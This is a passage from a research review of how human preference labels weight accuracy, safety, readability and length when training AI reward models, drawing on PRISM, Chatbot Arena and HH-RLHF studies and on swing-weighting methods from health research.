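Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested hidden context in real feedback. In a dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged half the comparisons by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, and the combined data did not indicate which question the annotator had answered. They then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

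| Training labels | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Agrees with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model is between the other two on both measures. No annotator had decided how much helpfulness should make up for harm, so the balance came partly from how many labels of each kind were in the dataset. A model that estimated a range of scores for each response, and ranked responses by the low end, put the harmful response first only 13.4% of the time. Its agreement on helpfulness was 66.2%.

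### A different rationality for each label

Some models of feedback multiply the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a rationality parameter. A higher value means that choices follow the scores more consistently. Liu and colleagues describe versions with a separate value for each annotator, to allow for some people being more careful than others. But this changes all of an annotator's weights by the same factor, so it can correct attenuation but not a tendency to miss factual errors while noticing poor layout.

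Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead propose a separate value for each label. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as relying too heavily on the first piece of information. The rationality of that label is then

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

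θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ at .5 and k at 10, a label with a D of .1 has a rationality of .98. A label with a D of .9 has a rationality of .02, so it has very little influence on the reward model. Because D depends on the response the annotator chose, a correct choice on a misleading question keeps its full influence.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to trigger biases, using simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. In the larger dataset, with 2,900 test questions, the original language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed rationality lowered this to about 1.7%, whichever fixed value they used, while training with label-specific rationality raised it to 67.6%. When five in six labels favoured the biased answer, the method reached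 53.5%.

Every fixed value failed, as one would expect, because changing the influence of all labels equally leaves the biased ones in the majority. The new method's success depended on how accurately the judge identified each bias. For the 21 types of bias that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, results improved by over 80 percentage points compared with fixed rationality. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, they improved by at most one point. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where it consistently picked the wrong answer as the biased one.

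The labels were simulated and each question had a known unbiased answer, so the experiment did not test whether the method restores the relative importance of accuracy and readability. In real feedback, a judge that misses the same factual errors as the annotators would give their mistaken labels full weight. It could also treat a sincere preference for clear writing as a bias and give it less weight. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's choices risks being paternalistic.

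## Analyses of human feedback on AI responses

Real feedback is hard to interpret because an annotator who misses a factual error can give the same label as one who notices it but doesn't mind. The PRISM dataset is unusually helpful because its participants said what mattered to them before rating responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared these stated priorities with the ratings for 1,396 people, who had rated 29,347 responses from 21 models in late 2023.

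### Importance ratings in PRISM

Before talking to any model, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate statements that began "It is important that an AI language model...". Chen and colleagues analysed seven of these statements.

| The model's responses should... | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| be helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| be factual and informative | 88.7 | 16.2 |
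| be well written and coherent | 86.8 | 16.2 |
| be safe | 80.5 | 25.1 |
| cover multiple viewpoints | 76.0 | 19.8 |
| be creative and inspiring | 69.8 | 22.2 |
| reflect the participant's values | 54.2 | 26.3 |

Dividing each mean rating by the total gives helpfulness a share of .16 and personal values a share of .10, while an equal split would give each of the seven statements .14. The largest share is only 1.65 times the smallest, and 33 people gave all seven statements the same rating. These numbers aren't clear evidence of equalising, because they come from ratings rather than weights.

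People rated the statements without being told how much of each quality they would gain or lose, and without having to trade one quality for another. Someone who would give up a lot of polish to avoid one factual error can still rate both polish and factuality at 90, because a high rating for one doesn't require a lower rating for the other. Several mean ratings were so close to 100 that there was little room to rate one quality as far more important than the rest. The factuality statement also combines informativeness and accuracy, although a response can be informative and wrong.

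Chen and colleagues therefore relied mainly on each person's relative priorities, which they calculated by subtracting the person's average from each rating and dividing by the person's standard deviation. This excluded the 33 people whose ratings were all the same. They also reported results for the absolute ratings.

### What the ratings rewarded

In each conversation, up to four models answered the participant's opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of the text. Seven were proxies for attributes in the survey. For example, they used cautionary phrases as a proxy for safety. The survey had not asked about the other five, which included length and formatting. The regression compared answers to the same prompt and removed the average differences between models.

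| Feature | Change in rating for one standard deviation more |
|---|---|
| Length (not surveyed) | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt (stand-in for helpfulness) | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings (not surveyed) | +1.93 |
| Coherence (stand-in for good writing) | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases (stand-in for safety) | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers (not surveyed) | −2.14 |

As a group, the five unsurveyed features explained at least as much as the seven stand-ins. The model and the display position alone accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding the stand-ins raised this to 22.6%, and adding the unsurveyed features instead raised it to 23.1%. Of the individual features, only length had a larger effect than relevance.

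The analysis does not show that participants cared about length and ignored safety. A response can be safe without containing any cautious phrases. The analysis estimated factuality from the density of numbers and capitalised words, which can be high in a false answer, and nobody checked the facts. The regression also removed average differences between models, so the estimated effects of the text features do not reflect one model being consistently more accurate than another.

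The participants' ratings confirm that most of the stand-ins were weak. After each conversation, participants rated their chosen response on qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. The density of numbers and names had almost no relationship with perceived factuality (a standardised coefficient of .01), and cautious phrases had almost none with perceived safety (−.01). Length had a stronger relationship with perceived factuality (.09). People may have rewarded length partly because they thought longer responses were more informative, and they may often have been right, since the median response was only 57 words long. The large effect of length is consistent with misallocation, but the ratings can't show how much of that effect was a mistake.

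Such results depend on which attributes the analyst includes, as another analysis of PRISM shows. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) used a Google classifier to estimate whether each response showed reasoning, compassion, toxicity and other qualities. Reasoning and nuance, which they combined because they were closely correlated, predicted ratings most strongly. But their regression did not include length, and Chen and colleagues' did not include reasoning. If well-reasoned responses tend to be longer, each regression attributes some of the effect of the quality it omitted to the one it included.

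The two studies also report similar differences between people. Participants who thought AI should reflect their values gave reasoning less weight in one study and length less weight in the other. These could be two separate preferences or one preference that the studies labeled differently.

Kyrychenko and colleagues found that more toxic responses received lower ratings on average but were more likely to be the top-rated response in a conversation, mainly when the topic was controversial. This contradiction matters for preference labels because developers usually keep only the winning responses, and an analyst who did the same would conclude that people liked toxicity.

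### What priorities and requests predict

If people's stated priorities guide their ratings, those who put factuality first should reward it more. Chen and colleagues found almost no such pattern with the stand-ins. When they instead described each model by how other participants had perceived it, participants gave higher ratings to models that were strong on the attributes they had prioritised. An attribute's weight rose by .93 rating points for each standard deviation of extra priority, compared with .08 for the stand-ins. When the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong attribute, the average fell to −.06.

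So the weak link between what people said and what they rewarded came at least partly from poor measurement of the responses. The better measure is still crude because it describes a model's reputation rather than the response the participant saw, and the seven reputations had an average correlation of .92 across the 21 models. It also shows only that weights moved in the right direction, so a person could double the importance they assigned to factuality while its influence on their ratings changed by much less.

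Requests for shorter answers predicted how much weight participants gave length, but their relative priorities over the seven attributes did not. In written comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% asked for a shorter one. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations, including later ones. An increase of one standard deviation in these requests was associated with a weight .78 points lower, compared with an average weight of 5.56. These estimates are rough because the keyword rules for identifying requests found only about a fifth of them.

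### How much accuracy counts in Arena votes

PRISM has no independent measure of accuracy. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) added such a measure to data on 128,317 Chatbot Arena votes, cast in 2024 and 2025 on answers from 105 models. A language model, GLM 5.2, scored every response from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy alone. The researchers then estimated the weights of accuracy, length, formatting and tone in the votes, and let these weights differ between users.

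The table applies their estimates to a user with average tastes who chooses between two responses that are otherwise identical.

| Comparison | Difference in log odds | Chance of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 10 against 9 | .13 | 53% |
| Accuracy 10 against 7 | .29 | 57% |
| Accuracy 7 against 3 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Accuracy 10 against 1 | 2.9 | 95% |
| One standard deviation longer | .39 | 60% |

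Accuracy has the largest effect of any attribute over its whole range, but most of that effect is at the bottom of the scale. A drop in accuracy from 10 to 7 is one standard deviation, and it matters less than a one-standard-deviation increase in length, which makes a response roughly three times as long. A response that scored 7 for accuracy would therefore win about 52% of the time against one that scored 10 but was a third as long.

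Whether 57% is too low depends on what a score of 7 means. GLM 5.2's instructions allowed a score of 6 or 7 for a minor error or an unsupported claim, and a user who noticed a minor error but still preferred the response might be choosing sensibly. Voters reacted much more strongly to low scores, which shows that they give accuracy more weight than other qualities when an answer is badly wrong.

The average also hides large differences between users. In the main model, 16% of users give accuracy no weight. A version with three types of user fits the votes better. It gives 35% of users a weight near zero, 48% about a fifth of the average weight and 17% 5.3 times the average. In the last group, a response with an accuracy of 10 would beat one with an accuracy of 7 about 80% of the time. But the analysis can't distinguish users who cannot check an answer from users who don't care whether it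 is accurate, so the three groups could differ in knowledge as well as in values.

Errors in GLM 5.2's scores would also lower the estimate, because noise in an attribute's measurement shrinks its weight. When a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored a sample of the responses, its scores correlated with GLM 5.2's at .76. If the two models' errors are independent and equally large, the reliability of the scores is .76, and dividing .29 by it gives .38, which raises 57% to 59%. The correction should be somewhat larger, because the vote depends on the difference between two scores, and a difference between two similar responses is harder to measure than either score. If the reliability of that difference were only .5, the figure would be 64%. The two models disagreed most about intermediate scores. Of the responses that GLM 5.2 had scored from 4 to 6, Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 46% in that range.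 If both models miss the same errors, their agreement overstates their reliability.

Judge error therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole result. The other two explanations are that people give errors in responses little weight and that they often fail to notice them. Xing's proof about value and attention implies that the votes cannot distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have to check whether people notice errors.

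### Errors that annotators miss

In an older experiment, reported in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain in some cases and authoritative in others. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each response, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table leaves out responses that refused the request.

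| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers | First rate ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | .57 |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | .21 |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | .09 |

The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They received 60 pence per pair of responses, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so they probably spent less than three minutes checking both responses in a typical pair for seven kinds of error. Annotators who only pick the better response have even less reason to look for mistakes.

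In responses written without any instruction about tone, the crowdworkers reported about one factual error for every five that the researchers found. If a noticed error lowers a response's score by three points, the average error in these responses lowers it by only about 0.6. The average is less than 0.3 points for assertive responses and about 1.7 for cautious ones. Accuracy would therefore go from having three times the weight of readability to having less weight than readability, and a confident tone would protect a response from criticism. These error reports are the clearest evidence of misallocation in real feedback, although the researchers checked only around 60 responses for each instruction, from models that are now old.

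People also let their overall impression influence their judgment of individual qualities, which psychologists call a halo effect. Hosking and colleagues tested for this by sometimes replacing a response with one the same model had written for a different prompt. Such a response is irrelevant, but it should be no more likely to contain false statements. The crowdworkers nevertheless marked it down for factual errors and contradicting itself. An analyst who regressed overall ratings on these judgments would overestimate the weight of accuracy, because some of the reported factual errors reflected a general dislike of the response.

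A halo effect can make the weights of different qualities look more equal than they are. If a response's irrelevance lowers its ratings for relevance, accuracy and consistency together, it is hard to tell from a regression which of them lowered the overall rating. PRISM may have the same problem, because participants rated a response's qualities and their reasons for choosing it at the same time, after making the choice.

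### Rare errors and missing weights

Hosking and colleagues also ran one of the first regressions of overall ratings on specific errors. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked, and another group marked ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and errors in representing the user's request had much less influence. Four types of error, including harmful content, had no weight.

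The zero for harmful content does not mean that people were indifferent to harm. The crowdworkers marked only about 3 of the 900 responses as harmful, and the researchers used a Lasso, a regression that pulls every weight toward zero and removes the small ones. In the usual form of a Lasso, if the error types are uncorrelated, the penalty that they chose lowers the weight of an error found in a share p of the responses by

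.01 / [p × (1 − p)]

| Error | Share of responses | Reduction in estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 6.0% | 0.18 points |
| Refusal | 1.9% | 0.54 points |
| Harmful content | 0.3% | 3 points |

On a scale from 1 to 5, a harmful response would have had to lose more than three of the four available points for its weight to rise above zero. Removing the penalty would help little, because three examples are too few for a reliable estimate. Any analysis of ordinary feedback has this problem with rare and serious harms, so the regression will provide no information about them even though they may matter most to a developer.

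Rarity cannot explain the low weight of factual errors, because they were about three times as common as refusals. The penalty therefore reduced their weight less, yet refusals still had the highest weight. A better explanation is that some of the people who gave overall ratings had probably not seen the errors that others marked. The crowdworkers agreed strongly about which responses were refusals (.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less about factual errors (.64).

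Later work partly supports these findings. People again disliked refusals in both PRISM and Arena. Small inaccuracies also had little effect in the Arena estimates, but serious ones had a large negative effect, which a yes-or-no record of errors would hide. The evidence on assertiveness is mixed. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of .68 between assertiveness and rated quality, but in Arena, with accuracy held constant, assertive and tentative responses both did slightly worse than neutral ones.

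### The same feature in different datasets

All these regressions require someone to choose the attributes in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used a program to find them. They converted each response to a list of numbers representing its meaning, then trained a small neural network to describe the difference between two responses using about four of 32 possible features. A language model put each feature into words, and a regression estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

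| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
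| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

Many of the refusals in Arena were correct refusals of toxic requests, and voters chose the unsafe answer instead. These votes imply a negative weight on safety, which is worse from a developer's point of view than a weight that is too small, though it may accurately reflect what those users wanted. Annotators for HH-RLHF, whom Anthropic had asked to judge harmlessness in some comparisons, had the opposite preference. Combining the two datasets would partly cancel these preferences and leave a small weight on refusal that fits neither group.

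A large estimated weight can also be misleading. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, even though 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the responses and found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the prompt. The annotators were probably penalising irrelevance, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even in answers to people who had asked about it.

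These results provide little evidence about accuracy. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the numbers that represent a text's meaning are unlikely to reflect whether it is true. The features also captured only about two thirds of what a reward model could learn from the same labels.

### From labels to a reward model

A reward model could distort the weights further or correct some of the annotators' noise. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared a small open reward model before and after its developers trained it on HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label the responses for 19 features, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature added to the reward.

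| Feature | Reward before training | Reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |

This is the opposite of equalising. Before training, the reward model scored eloquent text higher and harmful text slightly higher. Afterwards, harmlessness carried about 2.6 times as much weight as eloquence. Annotators' labels can evidently shift weight toward a quality that matters when they are asked clearly about harm and the responses differ in it.

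The trained reward model still contradicted the human label on 26% of the pairs, though it was not necessarily wrong on all of them. GPT-4 Turbo labeled 73% of the pairs as showing no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. It also tended to agree with the reward model where that model disagreed with people. Among pairs on which the reward model contradicted the annotators both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where the reward model had matched them both times. Revel and colleagues could not fully determine whether the labels for many of those pairs were close to random or the two models misjudged harm in the same way.

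Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on labels from Arena, and it picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of the items in a safety test, where guessing would have scored 25%. When they reversed the 1,000 labels that most strongly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal, the score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the other tests. The problem came from the labels, because the reward model had accurately learned the voters' preference.

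### Agreement on attributes, disagreement on the winner

People can agree on how two responses differ and still disagree about which is better. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), seven people compared responses overall and on particular attributes. One prompt was a request for help with a message to a business partner about who would draft a contract. All seven found response A warmer and response B more direct. Six found A more persuasive, and the seventh gave no verdict. Overall, three preferred A and four preferred B.

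Nobody in this example missed anything obvious. The disagreement came from how much warmth and persuasiveness mattered relative to directness, or from some quality the researchers hadn't asked about. Yet a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the seven votes would put the two responses only 0.29 apart, as if everyone considered the advantages of A and B almost equally valuable.

Across 21 such cases, two people agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on individual attributes 92.8% of the time. Cao and colleagues picked these cases because language models disagreed about the winner, so the gap is larger than it would be in ordinary feedback.

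The attributes in the business message are also easy to judge from the text, but accuracy may not be. In a much larger comparison of language models acting as judges, pairs of judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, but on only 64.2% of those about factual accuracy. Annotators who agree about which response is warmer may therefore still disagree about which is true.

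Arena shows the effect of such disagreement on a large scale. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that a table raises a response's chance of winning to 54% for the average user, although 42% of users would prefer the response without one. They also estimate that 46% of users dislike emoji. The average weights on tables and emoji are close to zero because strong preferences on each side cancel out. A developer who looked only at these averages could wrongly conclude that users generally don't care about formatting.

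### Inconsistent judgments

Chen and colleagues, citing Ghafouri and colleagues (2026), note that some of the variation in feedback may also come from the same person judging differently on different occasions. Their own results suggest that these differences are substantial. For most features of a response, the weight a participant gave the feature varied at least as much from one conversation to the next as it did between participants.

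Some of this variation is reasonable, since people want different things from different conversations. Length mattered more when participants wrote long prompts or discussed controversial topics. Participants also differed from one another in stable ways. The spread that Chen and colleagues estimate for length implies that about 9% of participants preferred shorter responses, other things being equal, and the Arena estimate is also 9%. But participants had a median of six conversations, which was far too few to identify those people. When the researchers estimated each person's weights from two random halves of the conversations, the two sets correlated at only .02 on average.

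The effect of inconsistency on the weights depends on its source. If it adds the same amount of noise to every comparison, it only shrinks all the weights by the same factor. Careless clicks shrink large differences in score proportionally more than small ones. Suppose an annotator picks the wrong button in 20% of comparisons, whatever the responses are. A preference that should show up 95% of the time then shows up 77% of the time, and one that should show up 73% of the time falls to 64%. Converting these rates back to differences in score, 3 becomes 1.2 and 1 becomes 0.57, so the ratio falls from 3 to about 2.1.

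Random clicks can equalise weights when each pair of responses differs in only one attribute, because they weaken strong preferences more than mild ones. Most real pairs differ in several attributes at once, and random clicks then shrink the weights more evenly. A developer could distinguish random clicks from extra noise in the comparison by showing annotators some easy pairs twice. Extra noise would rarely change an answer about an obviously dangerous response, while random clicks would change it as often as any other answer.

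## Ways of asking that preserve differences in importance

Showing annotators the same pair twice can reveal careless clicks, but not an error they miss both times. Each distortion of the weights needs its own remedy, and researchers have tried only some of these on AI responses.

| Problem | Way of asking | Where the main tests come from |
|---|---|---|
| People state weights that are too equal, or ignore ranges | Swing weighting and trade-off questions | Health and decision research |
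| Attributes rise and fall together | Pairs that differ in one or two chosen attributes | Health research, with a partial test on AI responses |
| Annotators miss errors | Evidence or a checking aid before the judgment | AI-written text |
| Labels lose strength of preference | Finer scales or amounts of money | AI responses |
| Choices are inconsistent | Repeated comparisons | A small test on AI responses |
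| People apply different standards | Training and clearer questions | Paths through a simple game |

### Swing weighting

Swing weighting fixes the amount of each attribute before anyone judges its importance. A developer writing a rubric could do it in four steps:

1. Describe the worst and best level of each attribute among the responses under review. For accuracy, the worst might be one serious factual error and the best none.
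2. Imagine a response at the worst level on every attribute. Decide which single improvement, from worst to best, would matter most, and give it 100 points.
3. Score each of the other improvements against that one. A score of 50 means that the improvement is worth half as much.
4. Divide each score by the total.

Suppose the improvement in accuracy gets 100 points, safety 67 and readability 33. The table compares the resulting weights with those from a survey that asks how important each attribute is on a scale from 0 to 100.

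| | Accuracy | Safety | Readability | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing scores | 100 | 67 | 33 | |
| Weights from swing scores | .50 | .33 | .17 | 3 |
| Importance ratings | 90 | 80 | 70 | |
| Weights from importance ratings | .38 | .33 | .29 | 1.3 |

The same person could give both sets of answers. A rating of 70 only means that readability is fairly important, while a swing score of 33 means that improving it is worth a third as much as improving accuracy. The choice of method can change which response wins. Suppose response A is better than B by the full range on accuracy, but worse by the full range on readability and half the range on safety. A wins with the swing weights, gaining .50 and losing .33, but B wins with the weights from the ratings, because A then gains .38 and loses .46.

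Swing weights apply only to the ranges in the first step. If readability varies twice as much in the next batch of responses, and each unit of improvement is worth the same as before, readability's score should rise from 33 to 67. The weights then become .43, .29 and .29.

### Swing weights compared with choices

The method makes clear what a weight means, but people may still give scores that are too close together, as Rezaei and colleagues found with students. Two studies of patients also found large differences between swing weights and weights inferred from choices. Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, asked 459 Dutch adults with diabetes about devices for monitoring blood sugar. Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, asked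 307 people with lung cancer about treatments. Participants in both studies did a swing-weighting task and a choice experiment, in which they repeatedly chose between options whose attributes the researchers had varied by design.

| Patients | Most important attribute | Its weight from swings | Its weight from choices | Largest ÷ smallest, swings | Largest ÷ smallest, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
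| Diabetes | Monthly cost | .17 | .53 | 1.4 | 14.9 |
| Lung cancer, Italy | Five-year survival | .33 | .63 | 2.4 | about 13 |
| Lung cancer, Belgium | Five-year survival | .31 | .59 | 2.4 | about 30 |

Averaging across patients could explain why the weights in the diabetes result were so nearly equal. Whichello and colleagues also calculated weights from the patients' rankings alone, using a formula that always gives a person's first choice among seven attributes a weight of .37 and the last .02. No one's weights could be nearly equal under this formula, but the averages ranged only from .11 to .18, so the patients must have ranked the attributes in very different orders. Some probably had different priorities, and others may have found the task confusing. Patients rated it harder than the choice experiment, and 165 people abandoned the survey during it, compared with 101 during the choice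 experiment.

The lung cancer result is harder to explain by averaging, because most patients ranked survival first. They then scored the other four improvements at roughly 50 each, on average, so survival got only about a third of the total. This fits the earlier finding that starting at 100 keeps the lower scores high. But the prominence effect may have exaggerated survival's weight in the choices, so neither column gives the patients' true weights.

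One possible fix is to give people a fixed number of points, so that a higher score for one attribute means a lower score for another. When Veldwijk and colleagues had 14 of the Italian patients divide 100 points among the five improvements, the weights came closer to those from the choices. But fourteen people are too few to be conclusive, and in the experiment with students, dividing points was one of the methods more prone to equalising the weights.

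Both studies used online surveys, although swing weighting began as an interview with a trained facilitator and can be difficult without help. *Treatment preferences in spinal muscular atrophy* simplified part of a swing-weighting survey for caregivers after people struggled with a pilot version. The British government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* instead recommends discussing the trade-offs with a group of experts and decision-makers. A facilitator can then test the scores. Someone who has given accuracy 100, safety 67 and readability 33 should find the improvements in safety and readability together as valuable as the one in accuracy. If not, the scores need to change. Swing weighting therefore suits a small group writing a rubric better than thousands of annotators working alone.

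### Trade-off questions

In a trade-off question, the reviewer estimates how much of one quality would make up for a loss in another, instead of giving a score. For example, a reviewer sees an accurate response that is hard to read and an equally hard-to-read version with one factual error, then estimates how much clearer the second version would have to be for the two to be equally good. If the answer is three steps on a readability scale, avoiding the error is worth three steps of readability. A second question comparing accuracy with safety would complete the weights for all three qualities.

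This is the matching task in which Tversky and colleagues found that the more important attribute had less influence than in choices. A reviewer who would choose as if an error were worth three steps of readability might therefore answer "two", which makes the weights more equal. The units of the answer can also matter, since people tend to give more weight to information on the same scale as their answer. A developer can check for this by asking for the answer first in steps of readability and then in numbers of errors. If the two answers imply different ratios, such as 2 and 4, neither should go straight into a rubric.

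Another way to find the balance is through a series of choices. In *Patient-centered benefit-risk analysis of transcatheter aortic valve replacement*, a study of heart-valve treatment, patients chose between a less invasive procedure and an improvement in some other attribute. The researchers repeated the question with different amounts of improvement to find the amount patients valued as much as the less invasive procedure. Patients did not have to give a number, but because every step was a choice, the prominence effect could return and widen the gap between the weights.

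### Pairs that separate the attributes

Accurate responses are often clear as well, so it is hard to tell from ordinary labels which quality annotators valued. A developer can separate the two by taking a good response and making one version with a factual error, one with a confusing layout and one with both. An annotator choosing between the accurate but confusing version and the clear but wrong one must weigh accuracy against readability.

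Choice experiments in health research give some idea of how many comparisons it takes to estimate the weights. *Optimizing the design of a contraceptive microarray patch* uses a common rule of thumb from Johnson and Orme:

number of people > 500 × c / (t × a)

Here c is the largest number of levels of any attribute, t is the number of comparisons each person makes and a is the number of options in each comparison. For pairs of responses whose attributes each have two levels, the rule requires 500 comparisons in total, such as 25 people making 20 each. Orme advised at least doubling the minimum. *Medical Brain Drain* explains that the rule is rough because the number needed also depends on the design, the size of the weights and how much people differ. The review *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments* found that studies of the public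 or of clinicians surveyed about 1,000 people on average.

Estimating the ratio between two weights takes more data than estimating either weight alone. Suppose people pick the more accurate of two otherwise identical responses 71% of the time, and the more readable one 57% of the time. In log odds, the weights are .9 and .3, so the true ratio is 3. The table assumes that every pair differs in both attributes, that the attributes conflict in half the pairs, and that the estimates happen to be exactly right.

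| Number of comparisons | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1.8 to 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 to 5.5 |
| 4,000 | 2.4 to 3.9 |

With 500 comparisons, a developer could be confident that accuracy mattered more, but could not tell whether it mattered twice or eight times as much. The intervals are for the average weights of a group. Estimating one annotator's weights this precisely would take thousands of comparisons from that person.

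*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used part of this approach. In its experiment, 87 people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, but it had access to facts about the person for only one of them. With ordinary instructions about using those facts, people preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the other answer 41.9% of the time. The rest were ties. This is good evidence about the overall effect of giving the model personal facts. But the answers also differed in length, format and quality, so the researchers had to estimate weights for twelve features from 291 pairs. The resulting statistical model predicted 72.8% of choices by people whose data was not used to fit it. With only about 24 pairs per feature, however, it provides little evidence of how much more one feature matters than another. Editing a finished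 answer would change fewer things at once than generating a second one.

### Evidence before the judgment

Designed pairs will still understate the weight of accuracy if annotators miss the inserted error. The most detailed test of ways to help annotators find errors is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. The researchers also trained an AI system to search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict, then showed different groups different parts of its work.

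The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the AI system had been least confident. Its verdicts on these sentences were right only about 60% of the time.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI verdict was right | Correct when the AI verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and the verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

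Search results and quotations raised overall accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI system's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the system was right but misled them when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Showing two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, neither helped nor misled people.

By a later round, people from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and seeing the full reasoning with a verdict and a confidence score made them less accurate. Experienced annotators may therefore need a different tool from new ones, or no tool at all.

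A similar experiment gave stronger support for showing evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 crowdworkers checked claims with the help of an AI system, and access to the underlying documents strongly affected their decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim and only three never opened any. Even so, participants followed the AI system's advice in 36% of the cases where it was wrong.

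These experiments asked people whether something was true, while *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested an interface that helps people choose the better of two responses. It splits each response into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and links similar claims across the two responses. In a test with 160 participants, the interface raised the accuracy of choices by 4.7%, and by 6.4% when people were unsure, but each choice took 18 seconds longer.

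In this experiment, "accuracy" meant agreement with the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which came from other annotators. If those annotators had missed a factual error, a participant who caught it would have counted as wrong. The interface may also change how much weight annotators give each quality. A list of claims hides the layout and tone of the original response, and Shi and colleagues say it is unsuitable for judging them. Annotators who use it might give factual accuracy more weight because they notice more errors, or because they can no longer see how readable each response is.

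None of these gains would fully restore the weight of accuracy. If the annotator in the earlier example noticed half of the errors instead of a third, accuracy's effective weight would rise from 1 to 1.5, when it should be 3.

### Ratings, strength and written reasons

Even annotators who notice everything need a way to record it. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected three kinds of judgment about the same pairs of responses. Annotators first rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and explained why in writing. The NVIDIA team trained reward models on different parts of this information and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs, each with an accepted winner.

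| What the reward model learned from | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Which response was better | 91.5 |
| The same, with strength as a required gap in score | 91.5 |
| The same, with strength as a multiplier | 92.7 |
| Written reasons, followed by the winner | 88.1 |
| The winner only, in the same format as the reasons | 90.0 |

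The written reasons made predictions worse, although they can help a developer understand a surprising label. Ratings of all five attributes did no better than ratings of helpfulness alone. But a model trained on five attributes has to combine them into one score, so its result depends partly on the weights the team chose.

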